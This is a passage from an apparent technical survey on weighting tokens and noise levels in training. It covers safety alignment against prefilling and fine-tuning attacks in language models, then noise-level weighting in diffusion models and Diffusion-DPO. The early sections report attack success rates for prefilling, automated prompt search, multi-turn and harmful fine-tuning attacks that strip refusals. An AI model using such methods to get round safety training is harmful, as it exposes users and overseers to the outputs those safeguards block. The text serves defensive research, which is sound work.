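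The simplest version of the KL result also assumes that each position has its own parameters. In a real model all positions share parameters, and Young shows that training aimed at the opening can then shift later predictions as a side effect. Young expects that this shift won't make the model better at turning back from a harmful answer. A KL profile can't test this, because KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions moved, not whether they became safer. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that a reasoning model's KL divergence is high throughout its answers on safety data and low on general data. This is consistent with deep alignment but doesn't establish it.

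*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) provides better evidence. It measured how much less likely unsafe tokens became. At positions 20 to 100, a staged training order increased the average reduction from 3.3 to 9.0 nats and made the models more resistant to prefilling. Training can therefore affect later tokens without position weights, so Young's claim that deep alignment requires a different objective is too strong.

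### Training the model to turn back

Qi and colleagues filled the gap in the data with recovery examples, in which the model is given a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer and must continue with a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. Half the time the refusal came at the start of the answer; otherwise it followed between 1 and 100 harmful tokens. To keep the model useful, they mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers.

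The stated weights were 0.2 for safety and 0.8 for ordinary requests, implemented by putting 16 safety examples and 64 ordinary ones in each batch. The 0.2 is therefore a share of examples, and safety's effective weight was probably larger. The model assigned low probability to a refusal after harmful text, so those tokens produced larger gradients than the ordinary answers, which it would already have given.

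The table shows how often the model continued harmfully after harmful openings of different lengths. The last column gives its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following.

| Longest harmful opening in training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery examples | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% | 51.8% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% | 50.9% |
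| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% | 50.7% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% | 49.5% |

Training on openings of up to five tokens mostly protected the model against openings of about that length. Training on longer openings protected it against openings of more than 100 tokens, but lowered its AlpacaEval score by about two points. Scores on knowledge, mathematics and coding tests barely changed.

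The training also helped against other attacks, though less against some. An attack that automatically searches for text to add to the prompt succeeded 36.5% of the time before the training and 18.4% after. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still raised the harmful-answer rate to 55%, compared with 89% for the original model.

Young's recovery penalty applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. It adds a loss whenever the model, partway through a harmful answer, gives a low probability to tokens that start a refusal. The penalty has strength μ and shrinks by a factor γ with each position. Past the harm horizon, the best probability P of such a token satisfies

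$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\log\frac{P_{\text{ref}}}{1-P_{\text{ref}}}+\mu\,\gamma^{\,t-1}$$

If the reference model turns back with probability 1%, a constant penalty of 5 raises this to 60%, with a KL divergence of 2.1 nats at that position. If γ is 0.98, the penalty shrinks to 1.9 by token 50 and raises the probability there to only 6%.

The formula assumes that each harmful opening has the same weight in the penalty as in the KL constraint. In Young's full objective, the KL constraint weights an opening by how often the trained model writes it, and a model that usually refuses almost never writes one. The constraint then does little to limit the shift, which could be much larger than the formula gives. The list of recovery tokens is another weak point, because a word such as "I" also starts many sentences that aren't refusals. Young did not test any of this on a real model.

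*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts reinforcement learning from points where the model's own reasoning has turned unsafe. A guard model checks the reasoning token by token as the model works on a request. When the reasoning turns unsafe, the software stores the text up to that point. The model later restarts from there and earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is safe. On harmless requests, it earns the reward only if it answers, which is meant to discourage needless refusals.

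This addresses the weakness in the numerical example, because the model now visits unsafe states often enough to learn from them. The model still has to recover in some attempts, because the advantages are all zero when every answer in a group fails. Zhang and colleagues found that the method made models more resistant to attacks, especially unfamiliar ones, and preserved their mathematical ability. They attribute this to training on each model's own current mistakes, which unsafe openings written in advance may not resemble.

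### A tighter constraint on the first five tokens

If safety depends on the first few tokens, later fine-tuning can remove it quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The largest gradients were on the first tokens, where the training answers differed most from the model's predictions.

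Harmless data can have a similar effect. After ten steps on Samsum, a dataset of conversation summaries, the harmful-answer rate was 22.1%, and hundreds more steps raised it only to 25.5%. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model strongly expected to open with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the summaries began directly. Training the model to drop such openings produced large updates at the first positions, which may also have disrupted refusals. The problem also occurs in models other than Llama 2. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that fine-tuning a Llama 3 model on 100 harmless examples raised its harmful-answer rate to 75.4%.

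Qi and colleagues therefore designed a fine-tuning loss with a separate β for each position:

$$L=-\sum_t\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\big(\beta_t\,\ell_t\big)$$

Here ℓ_t is the log-ratio of the training token, with the safety-trained model as the reference. The gradient is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, except that each token's term is multiplied by 2σ(−β_tℓ_t). This factor starts at 1 for any β_t, because the loss is divided by β_t, which cancels the larger first step that a larger β_t would otherwise cause. The factor falls as the token becomes more likely, and it falls faster when β_t is larger.

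"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" sets β, the strength of the constraint on each token, to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for tokens 2 to 5, and 0.1 for the rest. Once the log-ratio between the fine-tuned and original models' probabilities for a token reaches 1 nat, that token's gradient is multiplied by 0.24 if β is 2 and by 0.95 if β is 0.1. Fine-tuning therefore soon has little effect on the opening, while the rest of the answer trains almost normally.

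After fine-tuning on Samsum with this loss, the model gave harmful answers to 3.2% of harmful instructions, compared with 23.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Summary quality, measured by overlap with reference summaries, was 50.1 compared with 51.7. But the runs with the new loss also used warm-up, in which the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten steps, and the ordinary run did not. Further runs separate the effects of the two changes.

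| Fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful answers after harmful data | Harmful answers after Samsum | Summary quality | Accuracy after mathematics data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 23.4% | 51.7 | 41.7% |
| Ordinary, with warm-up | 89.4% | 3.8% | 51.9 | 41.6% |
| β by position, no warm-up | 29.1% | 23.1% | 50.2 | 37.2% |
| β by position, with warm-up | 4.6% | 3.2% | 50.1 | 37.4% |
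| β = 0.1 everywhere, with warm-up | 86.2% | 3.9% | 51.7 | 39.4% |
| β = 0.5 everywhere, with warm-up | 7.2% | 3.5% | 49.8 | 34.8% |
| β = 2 everywhere, with warm-up | 0.5% | 2.4% | 42.5 | 2.1% |

On Samsum, warm-up alone achieved nearly all of the improvement, and the position weights without warm-up achieved almost none. This is because the factor starts at 1, so the constraint can't act until the model has changed, and by then a few full-sized steps may have done the damage. Warm-up is a good first option for a team that fine-tunes on trusted data, since it had no measurable drawback here.

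The position weights matter when the data are harmful. In that case, warm-up alone left the rate at 89.4%, and adding the weights lowered it to 4.6%. A uniform β of 0.5 did nearly as well on this test, at 7.2%, but it was about half as effective against two other kinds of harmful data and reduced mathematical accuracy more. The position weights reduced mathematical accuracy by about four points in Llama but did not reduce it in Gemma.

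Protecting the first five tokens suits models that refuse in their first words, but it would protect the wrong tokens in a model that reasons at length before deciding. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) instead picks out 50 safety-related tokens by comparing a safety-trained model with its base model, and constrains them wherever they occur.

### Weights on particular words

In DPO, the model can satisfy a preference pair just by making the first token of the harmful answer very unlikely. Training then does little more to reinforce the refusal, and the rest of the harmful answer can stay as probable as before, given its first token.

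Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, separate the two aims. Their method, DOOR, adds a supervised loss on refusals that follow harmful openings to a second loss that makes harmful answers less likely. The first loss keeps its full coefficient however unlikely the harmful answer becomes. A variant called W-DOOR also weights each refusal token by

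$$w_t=\Big(\frac{p_t}{q_t}\Big)^{1/\tau}$$

where p_t is the token's probability under a model that has already had safety training, for example with DPO, q_t is its probability under the reference model, and τ is 5. A token gets a weight of about 2 if p_t is 30 times as large as q_t, and about 0.5 if q_t is 30 times as large as p_t. The weight multiplies the token's loss from outside, so a larger value means a larger update.

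The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. The multi-turn attacks build up to a harmful request over several messages, and XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Training | Prefilling attacks that succeed | Multi-turn attacks that succeed | Refusal rate on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| Recovery examples only | 7.1% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
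| DPO | 21.0% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

Recovery examples account for most of the improvement against prefilling. The token weights cut the remaining attack success rate from 5.5% to 3.4%, but refusals on XSTest rose by about three points. Zhao and colleagues think some of the harmful openings in their training data were cut too short to contain anything harmful, which would have taught the model to refuse after innocent text. A larger weight on refusal words would strengthen that mistake. Multi-turn attacks remained a serious problem with every method.

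Bach and colleagues instead penalise "base-favoured tokens", which the base model considers more likely than the safety-trained model does. They treat these tokens as signs of incomplete safety training. But each model's token probabilities add up to 1, so any training that changes them will produce some base-favoured tokens. The ones they found were mostly punctuation and formatting, and they became less common at later positions, where safety training should have been least complete.

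Their method works better than this reasoning suggests. It penalises the squared logits of the top 100 such tokens and trains the model towards predictions that exaggerate the difference between the safety-trained and base models. The success rate of prefilling fell from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B, with little change in general ability. On Llama-2-7B, recovery examples did almost as well, with a success rate of 0.8% compared with 0.5% for their method. Much of the effect may come from the exaggerated predictions, and a run without the penalty would show how much.

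### Evidence for concentrating on early decisions

The results so far favour spreading safety training over more of the answer, but Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, improved safety with OPSA, a method whose updates fall mainly on early tokens. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model with an extra instruction to be safe. The trained model writes its own answers without that instruction, and the loss is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at each token.

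OPSA weights positions implicitly, according to where the teacher and student disagree. On harmful requests, this disagreement peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was also large on particular words, such as "Sure" and "Here".

Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers the model had written itself. Across five reasoning models, OPSA scored 4.0 points higher on a combined measure of harmful answers and needless refusals, and 3.0 points higher on reasoning tests. It did better against prefilling on all five models, and no prefilling attack succeeded on two of them. But it did worse on three of the five against an attack that repeatedly revises its prompt based on the model's answers.

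This doesn't show that shallow alignment is safer. OPSA differs from the comparison method in two ways: it trains on the model's current answers, and it uses the teacher's full predictions instead of single example tokens. Fu and colleagues didn't test OPSA with its loss spread more evenly over positions. Early in training, the model's answers also include harmful ones, so the teacher's predictions can train it to switch to a refusal partway through, much as recovery examples do. The gain in reasoning supports one part of their argument, that a safety loss can do less damage if it leaves alone the tokens on which the model already behaves well. But after 30 tokens of a harmful answer, the teacher's predictions largely matched the untrained model's, so they could do little to train the model to switch to a refusal later than that.

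*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains the model to assess the request first and then write a token that commits it to a decision. Training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision token, and had little effect after it. When the researchers overwrote that token, the reply became safer or less safe, in line with the new decision. The safeguard therefore no longer rests on the opening words, but it still depends heavily on one token.

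## How noise-level weights shape what a diffusion model learns

A diffusion model generates an image by moving from high noise to low, so it determines some parts before others, as a language model determines early tokens before later ones. The weight on each noise level influences which image features the model learns well.

### What each noise level settles

In *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2022) added noise to images, had a trained model remove it, and compared the results with the originals. When the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of the noisy image was below 0.01, the result shared only coarse features with the original, such as overall colour. Between 0.01 and 1 it also shared recognisable content, and above 1 the two looked identical. In the mixture (1 − t)x₀ + tε, an SNR of 0.01 corresponds to t = 0.91 and an SNR of 1 to t = 0.5. A safeguard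 against depicting a certain subject therefore needs weight at or above t = 0.5, because at lower t the subject is already visible in the noisy image.

In *The Generation Phases of Flow Matching*, Gagneux, Martin and colleagues (2025) added disturbances to a trained model's predictions during one part of the generation process at a time. Each disturbance reduced denoising accuracy by the same amount. Broad disturbances, such as a constant shift in brightness, changed the final image most when added early, at high noise. Fine disturbances did the most damage when added late, except for the very finest, which later steps removed.

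They measured damage with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better. The constant shift washed out the images but barely changed the FID, so a team that chooses weights by FID alone can miss a change that affects the whole image.

### The prediction target is a weight

A diffusion model can learn to predict the clean image, the noise, or the velocity, which is the difference between them. Let s be the share of clean data in the noisy image, so that noise has share 1 − s. In the notation used so far, s is 1 − t, though many papers call it t. With the velocity v = ε − x₀, rearranging the mixture gives

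$$x_0=x_t-(1-s)\,v,\qquad \varepsilon=x_t+s\,v$$

The same formulas turn an estimate of the velocity into estimates of the clean image and the noise. The noisy image x_t is known, so it cancels when the true values are subtracted:

$$\|\hat x_0-x_0\|^2=(1-s)^2\,\|\hat v-v\|^2,\qquad \|\hat\varepsilon-\varepsilon\|^2=s^2\,\|\hat v-v\|^2$$

| Share of data, s | SNR | Weight from clean-image loss | Weight from noise loss | Weight from velocity loss |
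|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 81 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1 |

The clean-image loss gives s = 0.1 a weight 81 times that of s = 0.9, and the noise loss does the reverse. Switching between them changes the relative weight of these two levels by a factor of more than 6,000, although the only change in the configuration file may be the name of the target.

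Kim (2026), in *Analyzing Learning-Dynamics Across Loss and Prediction Choices for Diffusion Models*, distinguishes what the network outputs from the quantity whose error the loss measures. If the output stays the same, changing the loss is exactly equivalent to changing the weights. *Less Noise, More Motion* uses the same conversion for models that generate human movement. Some of these weights grow without limit. For example, when a network outputs clean images but trains on the velocity loss, the weight is 1/(1 − s)². Kim caps it at 400 by keeping 1 − s at or above 0.05.

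Changing what the network predicts has effects that no loss weight can reproduce. Kim trained a transformer that cuts images into patches of 768 numbers and compresses each patch to 128 before processing it. Image patches lose fairly little information this way because their pixels are related. Random noise lacks this structure, so the compression discards 640 of its 768 dimensions. The error in predicting noise therefore cannot fall below 83% of the noise variance, and the measured error was 83.4%. With the same velocity loss throughout, FID was 20 when the network predicted clean images, 199 when it predicted velocities and 420 when it predicted noise.

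### When the weights would not matter

At each noise level, the best prediction is the average of the target over all clean images that could have produced the noisy one. That average doesn't depend on that level's weight in the loss. A network able to make the best prediction at every level would minimise every term of the loss at once, so any set of positive weights would lead to the same model.

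Real networks have limited capacity, use the same parameters for all noise levels, and their training stops before they reach the optimum, so the loss weights influence where the remaining errors lie. Kim trained the same velocity-predicting network on small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset using three losses.

| Loss | Average error in the clean image | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.05392 | 12.51 |
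| Velocity | 0.05359 | 1.68 |
| Noise | 0.05356 | 1.12 |

The average errors differ by less than 1%, but the FIDs differ by a factor of eleven. Kim offers what he calls a heuristic explanation: velocity errors add up during generation, and errors near the end matter most for natural images. The clean-image loss gives those final steps almost no weight. The pattern did not hold for the compressed transformer with clean images as its output, where the noise loss gave the worst FID of the three.

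Gagneux and colleagues tested the effect of sharing one network across noise levels by training ten separate networks, each on a tenth of the noise range. All ten used the unweighted clean-image loss, which had worked poorly for a single network. Together they came close to the FID of the best single network, but they denoised less accurately than that network at all but the lowest noise levels, so sharing also has benefits.

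The same experiments show that loss weights can change which images a model produces without changing its FID much. A model trained with a loss concentrated on the middle of the noise range had an FID similar to that of a model trained with the unweighted loss, but the two models produced substantially different images from the same starting noise.

### From the likelihood bound to learned weights

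The main weighting rules are easiest to compare as weights on the squared error in the predicted noise. The last column shows the ratio of the weight at an SNR of 100, where the image is nearly clean, to the weight at an SNR of 0.01.

| Rule | Weight on noise error | Purpose | Low noise relative to high noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood bound | β_t / ((1 − β_t)(1 − α_t)) | Assign high probability to real data | About 4.5 |
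| Simplified loss, 2020 | 1 | Better-looking images | 1 |
| P2, 2022 | 1 / (k + SNR)^p | Less effort on invisible detail | 0.01 with k = p = 1 |
| Min-SNR, 2023 | min(1, γ/SNR) | Less conflict between noise levels | 0.05 with γ = 5 |
| Learned weights, 2023 | 1/σ_i² for each group i of noise levels | Balance that adapts during training | Varies |

In the likelihood bound, β_t is the noise variance added at step t, and 1 − α_t is the total noise variance so far. The bound weights noise levels uniformly when they are evenly spaced in the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). But training usually draws steps uniformly, and on the common linear schedule of 1,000 steps, the log SNR changes fastest at the start, so the weight is about 1 at the first step and 0.01 at step 300.

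The simplified loss, which Choi and colleagues trace to DDPM, an influential diffusion model from 2020, drops this weight. It still strongly favours nearly clean images, because its weight on the clean-image error equals the SNR. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) says an explicit weight seems unnecessary because the noise has the same variance at every level, which keeps the targets from becoming very large or very small, but this doesn't make the noise levels equally important.

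Choi and colleagues argued that this still devotes too much training to detail nobody can see. Their perception-prioritised weighting, P2, gives less weight to high SNR. On 256-pixel images, it lowered FID from 7.86 to 6.92 for faces and from 9.60 to 6.95 for birds. With p above 2, the images kept visible noise because the final steps had almost no weight.

### Noise levels as tasks that can conflict

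In *Efficient Diffusion Training via Min-SNR Weighting Strategy* (2023), Hang, Gu and colleagues treat each noise level as a separate task for one shared network. They fine-tuned a model on narrow bands of noise levels, such as steps 200 to 299 of 1,000. The loss fell at neighbouring levels but often rose at distant ones. When the gradients of two levels have a negative dot product, a training step that lowers the loss at one level raises it at the other.

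The Min-SNR paper first tried calculating weights during training so that every noise level would improve, but this was slow and the results varied greatly with the sample. Min-SNR is a fixed rule that did nearly as well on the same measure of conflict between levels. It weights the error in the predicted clean image by min(SNR, γ), where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and γ is usually 5. With that cap, a level with an SNR of 81 gets five times the weight of a level with an SNR of 1, instead of 81 times.

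With Min-SNR, a transformer that predicted clean images reached an FID of 10 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 3.4 times as fast as with earlier weightings. With a U-Net, another type of network, the benefit depended on the prediction target.

| Network output | Weighting | FID after 200,000 steps | FID after 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | Baseline | 25.93 | 8.33 |
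| Clean image | Min-SNR | 7.99 | 4.28 |
| Noise | Baseline | 8.55 | 4.21 |
| Noise | Min-SNR | 7.32 | 4.14 |

Most of Min-SNR's gain for clean-image prediction comes from correcting a poor baseline. After a million training steps, a network trained to predict noise with all noise levels weighted equally did slightly better than the clean-image network trained with Min-SNR.

In *Addressing Negative Transfer in Diffusion Models*, Go, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether training on some noise levels makes a model worse at others, which they call negative transfer. They found that the gradients of two noise levels point in less similar directions the further apart the levels are. They then divided 1,000 steps into five intervals, trained a specialist model on each, and generated images with the ordinary model, using the specialist for only one interval. The specialist improved the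 images in three of the five intervals, by up to 7.56 FID points. This happened both in a model that works on pixels and in one that works on compressed images.

A specialist uses its whole capacity for a fifth of the noise levels, so some of the improvement may come from extra capacity rather than the absence of conflict. In the other two intervals, the specialist did no better than the ordinary model.

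Go and colleagues tried general methods for conflicting gradients as well as learned weights. For the learned weights, they gave each of the five groups a parameter σ_i and minimised

$$\sum_i\Big(\frac{L_i}{\sigma_i^2}+\log\sigma_i\Big)$$

where L_i is the noise-prediction loss of group i. Setting the derivative with respect to σ_i to zero gives σ_i² = 2L_i, so each group's weight settles at 1/(2L_i). A group with a loss of 0.02 gets ten times the weight of a group with a loss of 0.2.

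The learned weights were highest at high noise. Go and colleagues suggest that these levels are difficult and that ordinary training neglects them. The formula supports a simpler explanation. Noise is easy to predict in an image that is almost all noise, so the loss is small and the weight is large.

The method nonetheless worked well, reaching an FID of 6.17 on ImageNet, compared with 9.58 for Min-SNR and 12.59 for equal weights. But it can reduce variety. On a dataset of faces, one version improved FID from 24.95 to 20.19 but lowered recall, which measures how much of the real images' variety the model covers, from 0.40 to 0.36.

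### What later comparisons found

Recent work has explained the older rules better but has not found a rule that works everywhere. Li, Dong and Airoldi (2026), in *Soft-Min-SNR as a Smoothed KL*, derived a smooth version of Min-SNR, with the weight γ/(γ + SNR), by blurring the true and predicted distributions with the same amount of noise before measuring the KL divergence between them. The blur limits the precision of the comparison for nearly clean images, and γ sets that limit. Apart from a constant factor, the rule is P2 with p = 1 and k = γ.

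They also compared the rules on CIFAR-10, with three runs for each setting. Equal weights gave an FID of 10.62, Min-SNR with γ = 5 gave 11.56, P2 gave 13.44 and the likelihood weighting gave 24.18. The best smooth weighting reached 10.05, but its advantage disappeared when they generated images in 1,000 steps instead of 50. This weighting reached early FID targets with 10% to 21% fewer updates than equal weights, but lost this lead by the middle of training.

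Changing how often training sampled each noise level improved FID more than any of these coefficients did. With equal coefficients and a different sampling distribution, FID fell to 8.97. The new distribution raised the share of total weight at SNRs above about 7 from 11% to 40%. P2, Min-SNR and the smooth version all reduce that share, so none of them could have produced this improvement.

Gagneux, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Flow Matching*, also found that small images benefit from more weight at low noise. On CIFAR-10, a velocity-predicting network reached an FID of 3.71 with the noise loss, 3.90 with the velocity loss and 10.29 with the clean-image loss. Their explanation comes from statistics, where the best weight for a measurement is the inverse of its variance. If the clean data are Gaussian with variance τ², the uncertainty about the clean image after seeing the noisy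 one is 1/(1/τ² + SNR). The weight on the clean-image error should then be

$$w=\frac{1}{\tau^2}+\mathrm{SNR}$$

With τ = 1, this weighting is SNR + 1, which *Decouple-Then-Merge* (2024) lists among the established weightings. The learned weights of Go and colleagues follow the same principle, because a well-trained model's loss at each noise level approaches the uncertainty remaining at that level.

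This argument seems to contradict Min-SNR, which limits the weight at low noise. Hang and colleagues found that weighting the clean-image error by the SNR worked worst of the rules they tried, while Gagneux and colleagues found that it worked best. In their experiments, Hang and colleagues used compressed versions of 256-pixel images and mainly transformers, while Gagneux and colleagues used small uncompressed images and U-Nets and did not test Min-SNR.

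Image size is one likely reason why a threshold transfers badly. Averaging 8 × 8 blocks of pixels reduces the variance of independent noise 64-fold, so a smooth 256-pixel image with an SNR of 1 at each pixel has an SNR of about 64 when shrunk to 32 pixels. Its content is therefore much easier to recognise than the original SNR suggests. A model determines the content of larger images at a lower SNR, so a cap of 5 has a different effect at each size. Li and colleagues consider resolution a possible explanation for their results but did not vary it separately.

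A team that starts from a published rule should therefore multiply its coefficient by the sampling distribution and the factor from the prediction target, then check how much of the total weight falls in each SNR range. Alignment runs often inherit these settings from pretraining. However, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Timestep Weighting* that the best weights for reward-driven training depend on the reward and the stage of training. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* that the size of the preference signal varies between noise levels.

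## Weighting noise levels in preference training of diffusion models

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains an image model on pairs of images that people have compared. Its loss contains a weight for each noise level, and most projects set it to a constant. A constant weight gives each noise level a different KL constraint.

### From a preference over images to a loss at each noise level

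DPO needs the log-probability of each output. A diffusion model can't supply it, because countless denoising paths x_T, …, x_0 lead from pure noise to the same image. Diffusion-DPO therefore applies the KL constraint to whole paths:

$$\max_{p_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(c,x_0)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{0:T}|c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}|c)\big)$$

where c is the prompt. The KL divergence between two models' paths is at least as large as the one between their final images, so limiting the first also limits the second. The solution has the same form as in ordinary DPO. For a preferred image w and a rejected image l, it gives the loss

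$$L=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{0:T})}-\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{0:T})}\Big]\Big)$$

where the average runs over the paths that could have led to each image. Three further steps make this trainable:

1. A path's log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its T denoising steps, which equals T times their average.
2. The function −log σ is convex, so its value at an average never exceeds the average of its values (Jensen's inequality). Moving the average outside the function gives an upper bound on the loss, and training can then draw one noise level at a time.
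3. Nobody knows which path led to a given image, so training adds noise to the finished image instead. Each denoising step has a Gaussian distribution, which turns the average log-ratio into a difference between squared errors, multiplied by a weight ω_t.

The result is

$$L=-\mathbb{E}_t\,\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,T\,\omega_t\,(\Delta^w_t-\Delta^l_t)\big),\qquad \Delta_t=\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta\|^2-\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

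where ε is the added noise, and ε_θ and ε_ref are the two models' predictions of it. Kang and colleagues give the same loss, as do Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SIPO*.

The original loss depends only on the preferred image's total lead over the whole path. As a side effect of the second step, training on the bound pushes the model toward the same lead at every noise level, including levels where the two images differ only in invisible detail.

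### What a constant weight does to β

The exact weight follows from the KL divergence between two Gaussians. If step t adds noise of variance b_t, the total noise variance so far is n_t, and the sampler's steps also have variance b_t, then

$$\omega_t=\frac{b_t}{2\,(1-b_t)\,n_t}$$

ω_t is the likelihood bound's weight on the noise error, including the constant factor of ½. Each unit of squared difference between the two models' predictions counts for ω_t nats. Replacing ω_t with a constant is therefore equivalent to keeping the exact weight and making β proportional to 1/ω_t. The table shows the effect for the common 1,000-step linear schedule.

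| Step | Exact weight | Implied β, relative to step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearly clean) | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 60 | 0.016 | 0.32 |
| 300 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 1,000 (pure noise) | 0.010 | 0.49 |

With a constant weight, a pair is satisfied at the same difference in squared error at every noise level. That difference is about 100 times as many nats at step 1 as at step 300, so the constraint is loosest on nearly clean images. Restoring the exact weight isn't clearly an improvement, because it would concentrate the gradient on those same images.

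Settings for β also need care because a reported value may already include the factor T. Kang and colleagues use a β of 5,000 for Diffusion-DPO on images, and Yang and colleagues use 5. These would be the same setting if the 5,000 includes T = 1,000.

Flow-matching models have the same problem in another form. Ma and colleagues restate Kingma and Gao's result that each unit increase in the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio adds half the squared noise error to the path's KL divergence. If s is the share of clean data in the noisy image and training draws s uniformly, the exact weight on the velocity error is proportional to s/(1 − s). Dividing the weight that each common loss puts on the velocity error by s/(1 − s) gives that loss's implied β.

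| Share of clean data, s | Clean-image loss | Velocity loss | Noise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 9 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The values in each column are relative to that column's value at s = 0.5. For a DPO loss built on clean-image errors, the implied β is more than 6,000 times as large at s = 0.1 as at s = 0.9. As with token weights in language models, if a run stops early, the model may still change more at noise levels with a larger implied β.

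### Raising the weight at high noise

Kang and colleagues point out that earlier projects treated the weight as a constant even though it also controls β. They measured the implicit reward, −Δ_t, in ten noise bands and found that it was smallest at high noise, where an image's content takes shape. One likely reason is that both models' errors in predicting the noise are small there.

As a remedy, they sample high-noise steps more often and give them a larger weight, 1 + α·norm(1/√SNR), where norm rescales the values over the steps and α is 1 or 2. They keep the weight from dropping below 1, warning that a very small weight also weakens the KL constraint and can make the model degenerate.

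They also replace the reference model with a copy of the trained model every few dozen steps, until the reference has moved a set distance from the original. The table shows what each change contributed for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The win rate is the share of images that scored higher than the original model's image, averaged over five reward models.

| Updated reference | More high-noise steps | Larger high-noise weight | Win rate |
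|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 69.4% |
| No | Yes | No | 67.8% |
| Yes | No | No | 76.8% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 77.0% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 78.8% |

Updating the reference model produced most of the gain. The larger weight added about two points, and sampling more high-noise steps without the other changes made the results worse. The table has no run with the larger weight alone, so it doesn't show whether the weight helps when the reference model is fixed.

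The full method also ranked 60% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 48% for the published Diffusion-DPO model. Diffusion-DPO had therefore improved its images without learning to rank pairs better than chance.

### Removing unreliable noise levels

Yang and colleagues looked for the noise levels that make Diffusion-DPO unstable. For each denoising step, they calculated an importance weight, which is the step's probability under the model divided by its probability under the true denoising distribution. The weight fell below 0.9 only in roughly the first 60 of 1,000 steps, where images are nearly clean. Kang and colleagues also call the steps they target "early", but they mean high-noise steps, whereas Yang and colleagues mean low-noise steps. Both groups' advice would give nearly clean images less influence.

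The average logarithm of the importance weight is −ω_t‖ε − ε_θ‖², where ω_t is the exact weight. Both factors are largest on nearly clean images, so the noise levels with low importance weights are also levels where a constant ω leaves the KL constraint loose. The loose constraint may contribute to the instability, which Yang and colleagues attribute to noisy gradients and to training images that the model would not produce itself.

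Leaving out the first 60 steps made training steadier and widened the gap between preferred and rejected images, but the implicit rewards of both still fell. The first method, DPO-C&M, therefore also multiplies the loss by the importance weight, clipped to a range such as 0.9 to 1.1. Clipping to such a narrow range can't suppress a noise level, because a step with an importance weight of 0.2 still gets 0.9. Any suppression has to come from masking.

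The second method, SIPO, puts a clipped inverse of the importance weight inside the DPO loss, where it changes β by about 10% in either direction. The main text multiplies by this factor but the appendix divides by it, so it is unclear whether a larger importance weight should raise or lower β.

The table shows the total score of a video model, CogVideoX-2B, on the benchmark VBench. It scored 80.9 before preference training.

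| Method | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 81.2 | 67.3 |
| DPO-C&M | 81.4 | 81.5 |
| SIPO | 81.5 | 81.7 |

Masking and clipping prevented the collapse, and SIPO's extra factor added little. The runs also differ in β, which was 2 for Diffusion-DPO and 0.02 for the other two. Yang and colleagues chose each value by testing how sensitive the method was to β, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise levels.

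### Training on only part of the denoising path

Many reinforcement learning methods assign an image's final reward to every denoising step, much as GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Less, Achieve More*, argue that this wastes effort on the earliest and latest steps. At the earliest, noisiest steps, the final reward is a poor measure of the step the model took. By the latest steps, the reward has stopped improving, and training on these steps mostly exaggerates details that the reward model scores highly.

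AdaScope predicts the finished image at each step. It starts training at the step where the match between that prediction and the prompt begins to change steadily, and stops at the step where the predicted image's reward begins to change steadily. On average, it trained on steps 5 to 32.

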